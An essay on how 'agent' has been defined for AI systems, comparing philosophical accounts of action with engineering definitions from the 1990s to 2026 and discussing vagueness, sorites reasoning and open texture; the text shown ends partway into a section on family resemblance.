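# Defining AI agency as capabilities change

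## What is agency, and why is it hard to define for AI?

Agency is, roughly, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and an agent is anything that has it. Adult humans are the standard example. Most people would add dogs, but bacteria and computer programs are contested. The dispute is mostly about what else agency requires. Some philosophers require beliefs and desires, or the ability to act on reasons. Others require a living body. Many engineers call any software that takes steps towards a task an agent. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the dispute practical, because companies now sell programs as "agents" and those programs can do more each year. They have some features of an agent and may lack others, whereas the adult humans philosophers had in mind almost always have them all.

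### Doing something and having it happen

Philosophers usually approach agency by distinguishing what people do from what merely happens to them. Davidson (2001) describes an ordinary morning in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection whose central papers date from 1963 and 1971. The sound of a violin wakes him, and he gets up, washes, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. He counts getting up and washing as things he did, and waking and stumbling as things that happened to him.

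Davidson distinguishes three ways a person might spill a cup of coffee. He might tip the cup over on purpose. He might tip it on purpose believing it holds tea, in which case he spills the coffee, but not intentionally. Or someone might jiggle his hand, in which case the spill is not his action at all. In the tea case, he intentionally emptied the cup, and that was the same event as spilling the coffee. Davidson therefore proposes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description. An officer who sinks the *Bismarck* with a torpedo, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, is the agent of the sinking because he meant to sink the ship he was aiming at.

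Everything then depends on what "intentional" means. The British philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, had already offered a test: an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that a positive answer would give a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", but it does if they reply "For no particular reason", since they accept the question even though they have little to say in answer. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, and it does start from what people can ask one another. Anscombe did not think that reasons of this kind cause actions, and wrote that a motive "is not a cause at all".

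Davidson thought that when a person acts for a reason, the reason causes the action. The reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (wanting them, valuing them, feeling bound to do them) and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that flipping the switch will give it. Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. A violinist may want to annoy the neighbours and know that practising will annoy them, but practise only because there is a concert on Friday. Davidson challenged his opponents to explain, without appealing to causation, what it means to act because of one reason and not the other.

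The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a standard conception of action from a standard theory. The standard conception, which Anscombe and Davidson share, explains action in terms of intentional action and ties intentional action closely to reasons. The standard theory is Davidson's causal version, which requires that the right mental states cause the behaviour in the right way. Specifying "the right way" has proved difficult. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not act. In the introduction to his collected papers, Davidson conceded that the request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

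For a machine, the first difficulty is whether it has beliefs and desires at all. Instrumentalists hold that it is correct to attribute them wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, a view that presents no obvious obstacle to artificial agency. Realists require the right internal states with the right contents, and it is far from clear which machines have those. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require competence with language. This requirement excludes dogs, but it is harder to use to exclude a program that writes fluent English, although he did not claim that competence with language proves that something has beliefs and desires.

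In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong separates the question of whether a piece of behaviour is an action from the question of whether the thing behaving is an agent. Philosophers of action had mostly treated these as one question. Those writing about healthy adult humans could skip the question about the agent because nobody doubted the answer, but nobody can skip it with machines. An output that a program reaches through learning differs from one caused by a faulty circuit, much as doing something differs from something merely happening. As Wong points out, this difference does not yet show that the program is active in any substantial sense.

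### What engineers mean by "agent"

AI engineers work with a much weaker notion. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes gathering 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter and using a language model to sort them into 13 groups. He eventually settled on the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM, or large language model, is a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces text in reply to text.

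The loop starts when a user gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a way to run code or search files. The model's output can include a request to use one of these tools. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the record of the conversation. The model then produces its next output from that longer record, which serves as its short-term memory. This repeats until a stopping condition is met, usually that the task is done. Willison did not require that a user set the goal, because in some products one language model already gives goals to another.

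The loop description does not mention beliefs, desires or reasons. Willison writes that humans form their own goals and answer for their decisions, while AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium held that May, where Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued similarly that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, while AI agents pursue ends that other people assign. This is a fair description of most current products, but it is less clear whether it marks a difference in kind. At the same symposium, Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose goals also depend a good deal on biology and upbringing.

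AI systems have quickly become more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working inside the company succeed at research tasks. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

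These hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, nearly doubled in about three months to over 45 minutes. The researchers suspected that users were giving the models less freedom than they could handle.

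Researchers are struggling to measure AI capabilities as they improve. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

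### Five test systems

Five systems will serve as test cases from here on.

| System | What it does | Where its goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it | The person who sets the dial |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Learns a map of the room by wandering, checks for dust, starts and stops itself | The manufacturer's design |
| Chess program | Evaluates positions and picks moves | The rules of chess, which fix what winning is |
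| Chatbot answering one question | Produces a single reply, without tools or further steps | The user's question |
| Coding agent that works for a day | Reads, writes and runs code in a loop until the project is finished | The user's instruction, plus sub-goals it forms on the way |

Only the coding agent qualifies under Willison's definition. The thermostat, the vacuum cleaner and the usual chess program contain no language model, and the chatbot has no loop. Under Davidson's theory, we can't classify any system in the table until we decide whether it has beliefs and desires.

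Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, draw the boundary elsewhere. They place a motion-sensitive light switch, which is similar to a thermostat, at the bottom of the range, with hardly any agency. They see little reason not to call the robot vacuum an agent of some kind, as long as its limits are kept in mind. The chess program AlphaZero, which reached championship level by playing against itself, has considerable autonomy, but only within a single game. Systems that only classify or predict, such as those that recognise handwritten digits, do not usually count as agents, because they take no further action. The one-question chatbot is close to that group because its reply is also just an output, but it is harder to classify because a person might act on the reply.

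### What a definition is for

Chai and Railton observe that definitions of agency vary with the purposes people have for them. Logic distinguishes a definition's intension, the condition it states, from its extension, the set of things that meet that condition, and this distinction helps in comparing definitions of agency. For example, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" is an intension. The definition's extension grows whenever a company launches another product that does this, even though the wording stays the same.

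A condition is necessary for agency if nothing counts as an agent without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it counts. In Davidson's example, a man intentionally spills what he thinks is tea but is actually coffee. Spilling the coffee is his action, even though he did not intend to spill coffee. Doing something intentionally is therefore sufficient for its being one's action, but doing it intentionally under that same description is not necessary. The amended criterion, stated with "if and only if", is meant to be both necessary and sufficient.

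Definitions also differ in purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds. A descriptive definition reports how people use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning regardless of earlier usage, so it can be unhelpful but hardly false. A real definition explains the thing itself, as a chemist does in working out what gold is, rather than what the word "gold" means. An explication is partly descriptive and partly stipulative. It keeps the uses of a word that matter for some purpose and stipulates the rest.

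Much of the disagreement over AI agents looks milder once these aims are separated. Anthropic's researchers noted that no agreed definition existed and stipulated one for their study, on which an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Willison was partly reporting how engineers had come to use the term and partly announcing how he would use it from then on. Davidson wanted to know what distinguishes actions from other events, whatever anyone calls them. So an engineer who says that a coding agent is an agent and a philosopher who says that it is not may both be right. But they do disagree if the engineer infers from the label that someone can hold the program responsible for what it did.

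AI makes agency harder to define because it can turn possible counterexamples into actual ones. A descriptive definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose that someone in 1900 had proposed that anything able to play a strong game of chess is an agent. There were no actual counterexamples, since every strong player was a person. But a chess program was already a possible counterexample, at least for those who deny that it is an agent, and engineers later built one. A definition based only on people and animals can fail in this way even if it describes them accurately.

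### Three ways for a definition to "shift"

People say that the definition of an AI agent keeps shifting. They may have any of three quite different events in mind.

New systems can come to meet a definition of agency without the definition changing. A 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. Today's coding agents didn't exist in 1995, but they meet that definition. Anthropic's researchers say their own 2026 definition is compatible with it.

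Whether a system counts as an agent can also change because the definition changes, even if the system stays the same. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from 1995 to 2024. Under the textbook definition, a thermostat is an agent because it has a sensor and a switch. A 2023 definition of agentic AI by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. A thermostat doesn't meet that definition because its maker specified everything it does.

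The remaining possibility is that the condition was always relative, like "advanced for its time", so the standard rises while the wording stays the same. For example, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep "frontier coding agents" for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. "Frontier" roughly means among the most capable now available. An agent at the frontier in March 2026 could drop out by October because better ones had appeared, even if neither the agent nor the definition of "frontier" had changed.

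## How have definitions of an AI agent changed?

Definitions of an AI agent have both widened and narrowed since the 1950s. Most came from researchers who wanted to distinguish a new kind of program from the ordinary software of their day. Ordinary software has since changed so much that a boundary useful in the 1990s can look odd now.

### Demons and robots

Histories of the idea of an AI agent often begin with a pattern-recognition system from 1958. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) described a process that could improve its own recognition of patterns that nobody could adequately specify in advance. It used small programs called demons, arranged in four levels. Demons on the first level stored the image and passed it to the second level, where other demons computed its features. Each demon on the third level stood for one possible answer, such as a letter of the alphabet, and computed from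 a weighting of the features how loudly to "shriek". The decision demon on the fourth level chose the answer whose demon shrieked loudest.

Pandemonium was a design for a recogniser, not a definition. If its demons were agents, they were parts of a system, whereas most later definitions are about whole systems. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, note that people often credit Pandemonium with introducing the concept of agents to AI, but that researchers rarely made agents an explicit topic until the 1990s. In 2006, Selfridge thought that AI still lacked purpose. He told Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, that software needed to care about what it was doing. He granted that a program with the goal of winning games "sort of" cares, but thought this was only a beginning.

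*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the first indexed use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and colleagues. They described an "actor", a unit of computation, as an active agent that plays its role on cue and follows a script. Many people would now say that a program that follows a script is not an agent.

By the 1980s, a typical AI product was an expert system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. A human operator described the problem in symbols the program could process, the program returned an answer, and the operator decided what to do about it. Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, called such systems "closed" and contrasted them with newer robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. Maes defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment,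 using sensors to perceive it and actuators, such as motors, to act on it. Maes's examples include a vacuuming robot and a program that searches computer networks for a particular kind of data.

For Maes, a goal could be a state to reach, a reward to maximise, or an internal need to keep within limits. No part of the system had to represent the goal. One robot of the period had two modules. The first steered it towards the wall when it was too far away, and the second steered it away when it was too close. Together they made the robot follow walls reliably, although neither module was itself designed to follow walls.

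Maes did not count chess programs and diagnosis programs as agents, partly because they interacted with the world only through a person. That limitation reflected how engineers had connected the programs more than what the programs could work out. A chess program that plays on an internet server needs no operator. Maes also expected an agent to choose its own next problem, whereas a coding agent usually waits for a user to set one. So today's most familiar agents connect directly to their environment, but they still get their problems the way Maes associated with traditional AI.

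### Clocks, payroll programs and thermostats

Russell and Norvig (1995) require much less of an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook. Their definition, based on sensors and effectors, does not require a complex environment. Their table of agents includes a medical diagnosis system, whose actions are questions, tests and treatments. They treat the square-root function on a calculator as an agent that perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. Even a clock can count as an agent, though they call it "degenerate" because it perceives nothing. They consider it rational for a clock carried from California to Australia to keep showing Californian time, since it cannot perceive the move.

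They defined agents this broadly because they meant the notion to be "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Their stricter conditions apply to particular kinds of agent. A rational agent does whatever it can expect to score best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. An agent is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. A chess program that looked up every move in a table its designer had filled in would be an agent with no autonomy (and the table would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries). Bent attributes to this textbook a definition that also requires autonomy, persistence and adaptation to change, but the 1995 wording requires none of them.

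Meanwhile, "agent" was becoming fashionable. The World Wide Web had given people more information than they could handle, and researchers were building prototypes that filtered email and news for them. One consultancy forecast an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, feared that the word might become a "noise" term, and distinguished two ways in which people used it. On what they called the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

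- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of language
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The stronger notion adds concepts that people usually apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. These concepts can also be applied to simple devices. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is coherently described as a very cooperative agent. In this description, the switch transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to, and we flick it to tell it what we want. The description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because a mechanical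 explanation is simpler. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore propose that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description must mention beliefs, desires and the like.

Whether something meets that condition depends partly on what people know about it. A machine might count as an agent until somebody explains it simply, even though neither the machine nor the definition has changed. But complete knowledge does not always have this effect. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that a full technical description of a computer does not, in practice, help explain why a menu appears when someone clicks on an icon. Similarly, developers of large language models can inspect every number in the model but cannot predict its replies by working through the arithmetic by hand.

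Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that would exclude an ordinary payroll program, because people kept telling them that agents sounded just like programs. They reviewed ten existing definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, as they admitted their own had. Russell and Norvig's definition did not exclude the payroll program, because if the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, every program is an agent.

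Their own definition requires an autonomous agent to belong to an environment, sense it and act on it over time. The agent must also pursue its own agenda, which a designer may have given it, and its actions must affect what it senses later. The payroll program does not qualify because the payments it calculates do not normally change what it reads next time. It also runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. By the same reasoning, a spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might be.

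A thermostat and a bacterium both meet all these conditions. Franklin and Graesser accepted both as extreme cases of agents. They were more worried that the class was too large to be useful, and suggested adding requirements to define narrower classes for particular purposes, such as learning agents or mobile agents.

*Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter by Wooldridge, takes a similar approach. It defines an agent as any computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. This includes thermostats and a small program that changes an icon when email arrives. Reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability, which were conditions for being an agent in 1995, became conditions for being an *intelligent* agent. The chapter also sets a stricter standard for social ability, which now requires negotiating with others whose goals differ rather than just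 exchanging data.

### Agents that seek reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, a method of training systems through rewards instead of correct answers, widely adopted the word in the late 1990s. They use it for whatever selects the actions. At each time step *t*, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a number, the reward *R*. The agent's task is to choose actions so that the expected value of the following sum is as large as possible:

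*G<sub>t</sub>* = *R*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ*R*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + γ²*R*<sub>*t*+3</sub> + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose a robot vacuum earns one point for each dusty patch it cleans, and γ is 0.9. A route that reaches dust on the first and third steps is worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. One that reaches it on the second and third steps is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the robot should take the first route.

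The definition suits systems such as AlphaZero, which was rewarded for winning, but it is less clear what it excludes. Anyone can invent a reward for a thermostat, such as one point for each minute that the room stays within a degree of the setting. The thermostat would score well, but nothing in it responds to the score. Bent reports that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, also expect an agent to learn from its own experience. This requirement excludes the thermostat, but if a coding agent's language model stops learning when training ends, it also means the system was an agent during training and is not one in use, unless reading the record of its own earlier steps counts as learning.

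### Degrees of agency, then tools in a loop

By 2023, researchers had begun connecting large language models to tools. Bent describes one system from that year that combined a model with web search, code execution and automated laboratory experiments. It was far more flexible than a thermostat but still needed people to set its tasks and check its work. A yes-or-no definition of an agent could not express its degree of agency.

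Two groups treated agency as a matter of degree. Alan Chan and colleagues wrote about the harms that might come from "increasingly agentic" systems. As Timaite and Castelle point out, they avoided defining agency directly and instead described characteristics that make a system more agentic, including long-term planning and how directly it affects the world. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI used the word "agenticness" for how well a system can adapt in pursuing complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision, and divided it into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Timaite and Castelle reject talk of degrees because they think agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property that a system has.

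Defining agency by degree let researchers describe a more capable system as more agentic without changing the definition. But developers also needed to tell customers and one another what they were building, and from 2024 they returned to definitions with conditions that a product either meets or doesn't. Bent quotes two of these definitions. Anthropic described agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, required only that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which steps the program runs and in what order.

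These definitions sound alike but can lead to different conclusions about the same program. Suppose a company writes a program that asks a language model whether each incoming email is a complaint or a refund request, then runs one of two fixed procedures. The model decides the control flow, so the program seems to be an agent under LangChain's definition. It is not an agent under Anthropic's, because the company's programmers decided how to accomplish each task. It is also not an agent under Willison's 2025 definition, because there is no loop.

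Everyday usage was looser still. Rickard (2023), in *Norvig's Agent Definition*, complained that people were using "agent" for everything "from chatbots to for loops". A for loop repeats some steps a set number of times, and is among the most scripted kinds of software. This is one blogger's impression, but a definition that Bent quotes from the news site VentureBeat in 2024 is nearly as wide. It covers software that can reason and perform specific business tasks using generative AI, which would probably include the email program. Companies that sell such software have an interest in wide definitions.

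In its 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Taken literally, this definition drops Anthropic's 2024 condition that the model control how it does the task.

### Six definitions and five systems

The table applies six definitions to the five test systems. Some of the verdicts are debatable, since none of these researchers had this set of systems in mind.

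| Definition | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | Chess program | Chatbot answering one question | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes, 1994 | Doubtful: a room is hardly complex | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion, 1995 | No | No: it lacks social ability | No | No: it takes no initiative | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody has to enter the moves | No | Yes |
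| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | No | To a low degree | To a low degree | Hardly | To a high degree |
| Willison, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Each column covers a single system, so any disagreement within a column comes from the definitions' conditions. The thermostat is an agent for Franklin and Graesser (1996) but not for Willison (2025), because Franklin and Graesser required a system that senses and acts over time, whereas Willison required a language model with tools. The robot vacuum fails the weak notion only because it has no other agents to communicate with, which has little to do with whether it can clean a floor.

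A system that gains new capabilities can meet a definition it previously failed, even if the definition hasn't changed. A chatbot and a coding agent, for example, may contain the same language model. If the chatbot answers one question and stops, it fails Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition for the same reasons as their payroll program. Once engineers add tools and a loop, the files it writes affect what it reads next and it keeps working over time, so it meets the same 1996 definition. Similarly, a robot vacuum might meet the weak notion of agency if it could discuss its schedule with its owner and negotiate with other appliances.

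The coding agent is the only one of the five systems that passes every test in the table, including the four from the 1990s.

### Have definitions only become stricter?

Critics often complain that researchers tighten the definition of an agent whenever machines meet it, and some cases fit that complaint. Franklin and Graesser wrote a stricter definition than Russell and Norvig's because they thought the textbook definition covered every program. Willison's definition also excludes four of the five systems that Russell and Norvig's includes.

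But several later definitions are looser, admitting things that earlier ones excluded. Russell and Norvig classed diagnosis programs as agents a year after Maes had contrasted such programs with agents. Wooldridge helped to write a definition in 1995 that excluded thermostats and published one in 1999 that included them. Anthropic's 2026 wording is looser than its 2024 wording, although the later wording was used for a study of usage and may not reflect a change of mind. Older definitions also remain in use. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the third edition of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, also calls a thermostat an agent, with preferences that it arguably does not know it has.

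Some pairs of definitions cannot be ranked by strictness, because each includes systems that the other excludes. A language model that uses a calculator in a loop to solve a fixed mathematical problem is an agent under Willison's definition but probably not under Maes's, because nothing in its environment changes unless it acts. The robot vacuum is an agent under Maes's definition but not under Willison's, because it has no language model. Bent similarly objects that definitions focused on large language models overlook the wide range of agent research in AI.

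Adjectives also make the tightening look greater than it was. Russell and Norvig require little of an "agent" but much more of a "rational" or "autonomous" agent, so comparing their plain agent with the "agentic" systems of 2023 exaggerates the change. Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion, also from 1995, already required a system that people design or describe in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. Willison's definition, 30 years later, requires none of these.

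## Did agency ever have a sharp boundary?

Newborn babies, sleepwalkers and earthworms were hard to classify as agents long before anyone wrote software. So when Maes, Willison and others disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, there may be no true boundary for any of them to have missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* says a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and "agent" seems to have many. But vagueness is only one of several possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

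### From a light switch to a coding agent

Suppose an engineer starts with a motion-sensitive light switch and makes one tiny change to it every day. She adds a second sensor, then enough memory for one past reading, then for two. Eventually the machine can predict when someone will come in. Later she adds a very small language model and enlarges it little by little. She gives it one tool, then another, and lets it take two steps in a row, then three. After 10,000 changes, she has a coding agent that can work for a day.

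It is hard to believe that any one of these changes turned a non-agent into an agent. But then we can argue as follows:

- The light switch is not an agent.
- For every number *n*, if the machine is not an agent after *n* changes, it is not an agent after *n* + 1 changes.
- Therefore, the coding agent is not an agent.

The argument also works backwards. If the coding agent is an agent, and undoing one small change never stops a system from being an agent, then the light switch is an agent too. This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient version, one grain of wheat is not a heap and adding a grain never makes a heap, so a million grains are not a heap.

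The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites series. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, the term must apply at one end but not the other, and the cases must lie along a dimension that determines whether the term applies.

Not everyone agrees about the ends of the engineer's series. Russell and Norvig could accept that the light switch is an agent, and a philosopher who denies that machines have beliefs could say that the coding agent is not one. Neither faces a paradox in this series, but the philosopher faces one about human ancestry. Every human descends from single-celled organisms through an unbroken line of ancestors, and it is hard to believe that one of them was the first agent, born to parents that were not agents.

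The remaining condition is more troublesome. The number of grains more or less decides what is a heap, but the engineer's changes affect memory, language, tools and running time. If another engineer made the same changes in a different order, it might be impossible to say whose half-finished machine was closer to being an agent.

Willison could reply that one small change, adding the loop, does matter. But a model in a loop that always stops after one pass produces the same output as it would without the loop, so it would be odd if adding that loop made the machine an agent. If the number of passes matters instead, the paradox applies to passes as it did to grains.

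### Unknowable, unsettled or a matter of degree?

Epistemicists, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think the second premise is false. They hold that one change, perhaps the 4,117th, did make the machine an agent, but that nobody can find out which. Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word "agent", and that nobody can know all of those dispositions or exactly how they determine the boundary. Someone who calls the machine an agent just after the crucial change is right only by luck, because they would have said the same just before it.

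This theory preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Even its supporters grant that it is counterintuitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the function seems unknowable, not merely unknown, since we could recognise it only by checking that it gave the right boundaries.

If Williamson is right, engineers and advertisers may have moved the boundary of agency by using the word differently, and nobody could know how far. The natural response is to leave a wide margin and treat anything inside it as possibly an agent, but the theory gives no way to decide how wide the margin should be. It is also unclear whose use counts. Philosophers and engineers use "agent" so differently that the word may have two unknowable boundaries.

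In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine argued that the meaning of a vague word is unsettled rather than hidden. He held that if a vague sentence can be made precise in ways that make it true and in ways that make it false, it is neither. On the theory he defended, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise. "Some change turned the machine into an agent" is therefore true, because every precise definition puts the boundary somewhere. But it is not true of any particular change that it turned the machine into an agent. Critics find it hard to accept that the general claim can be true when no instance of it is.

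We can apply this to the yes-or-no definitions from Maes to Willison. If those are the admissible definitions, "the coding agent is an agent" is true because all of them include it. "The thermostat is an agent" is neither true nor false because only some of them include it. But "if the thermostat is an agent, so is the robot vacuum" is true because every definition that includes the thermostat also includes the vacuum. This suggests specifying a definition only when the choice affects the answer.

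People disagree about which definitions are admissible. If we admit one that requires a living body, "the coding agent is an agent" is no longer true. We can use Fine's theory to work out what follows from a list of admissible definitions, but a philosopher and an engineer who disagree about coding agents disagree about what belongs on the list. The definitions are not fully precise either. Maes's requires a "complex" environment, and we could construct a sorites series for "complex" too.

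Others hold that truth comes in degrees. Nicholas Smith argues that an adequate theory of vagueness must allow sentences that are truer than false ones but less true than true ones. A logic devised by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz shows how this might work. If *P* is true to degree *p*, and *Q* to a lower degree *q*, then "if *P*, then *Q*" is true to degree 1 − (*p* − *q*). Suppose that "the machine is not an agent" goes from completely true to completely false in 10,000 equal steps. Then each statement of the form "if it is not an agent after *n* changes, it is not an agent after *n* + 1" is true to degree 0.9999. The argument is tempting because every step is almost completely true, but the small losses add up to a completely false conclusion.

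We could report degrees of agency instead of classifying each system as an agent or not, but nothing justifies equal steps between degrees, or any other particular numbers. A single scale would also require us to rank every pair of systems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we may be unable to say which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness. Similarly, it is not clear whether a robot vacuum, which acts on the physical world, is more of an agent than a chess program, which plans further ahead. Scoring each dimension separately would avoid the need for an overall ranking, but would not settle whether either system is an agent.

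We could instead ask people what they count as an agent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes how the mathematician Émile Borel, who thought that questions about heaps were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", proposed a smooth curve to show how people's judgements change along a series of heaps. Such a curve could mislead for agency. If half of those surveyed call a machine an agent, everyone might be hesitating over a borderline case. Or the half who say yes could be engineers who are sure, and the rest philosophers who are equally sure that it is not an agent. More precise wording might help the hesitant group, but the confident groups would probably reject each other's wording.

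### Cases nobody foresaw

A word that isn't vague in practice can also fail to settle whether it applies to an unforeseen case. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined confirming that there was a cat next door by going to see it and stroking it. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, it might be a cat with extraordinary properties or it might belong to a new species. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle which, because nobody has needed to settle it. Waismann called this exposure to unforeseen cases "open texture" and thought that most empirical concepts have it.

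Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain how he distinguished open texture from vagueness. People use a vague word such as "pink" in a fluctuating way, and a more exact rule can fix that. For example, we could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. The use of "gold" may not fluctuate at all, but someone could still discover a substance that passes every test for gold and emits a new kind of radiation. No rule made in advance can prevent this, since we do not know where the next doubt will come from. (Many philosophers now exempt natural kinds such as gold, on the grounds that science discovers their boundaries.)

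Ben-Yami argues in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann wrongly treated open texture as the possibility of vagueness and seemed to think only definitions could set a term's boundaries. If established practice can also set them, "agent" may have had firmer boundaries than its definitions suggest, at least for familiar cases.

Rules have such problems too, because the words in them do. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart used the example to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Lon Fuller replied with a case that seemed to belong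 to the core, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should exclude it. Fuller's example suggests that even a sharp definition of "vehicle" would not settle every case, because we also need to know what the rule is for.

Suppose a company wrote a rule for its staff that every agent must sign the changes it makes to the company's records. A coding agent then changes a record. The language model chose the change, but the same model was working for thousands of other customers at the time. The harness carried out the change. The session log serves as the system's memory, and someone could copy it partway through the session, so that two sessions continue from the same past. It is unclear whether the agent that must sign is the model, the harness or the session.

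This is a problem of open texture, not a sorites problem. We could know every fact about the software and still not have an answer, because the rule assumed that whatever chooses an action also carries it out and remembers it, which is normally true of people. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when an assumption of this kind fails. Their example, taken from Simon Blackburn, is "mother". The word worked well while it was safe to assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, but reproductive technology made it possible for these to be different women.

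Shapiro and Roberts describe several remedies. People can decide the new case, let the word acquire more than one sense, or invent new words, such as "gestational mother". Engineers have already invented new words to distinguish models, harnesses and sessions. These distinctions make the system easier to describe, but the company still has to choose who or what signs. If the signature also determines who takes the blame for mistakes, the choice is about responsibility as well as language. Whatever the company decides, cases it has not thought of will still arise.

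### Agency as a family resemblance

The approaches so far are all compatible with agents having something in common, but Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that the things a general word covers always do. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked what board games, card games and ball games share, and found only overlapping similarities. Not all games have winners, and some require skill while others require luck. He compared the similarities to those among family members, who may share a build, a nose or a way of walking without all sharing any one feature.

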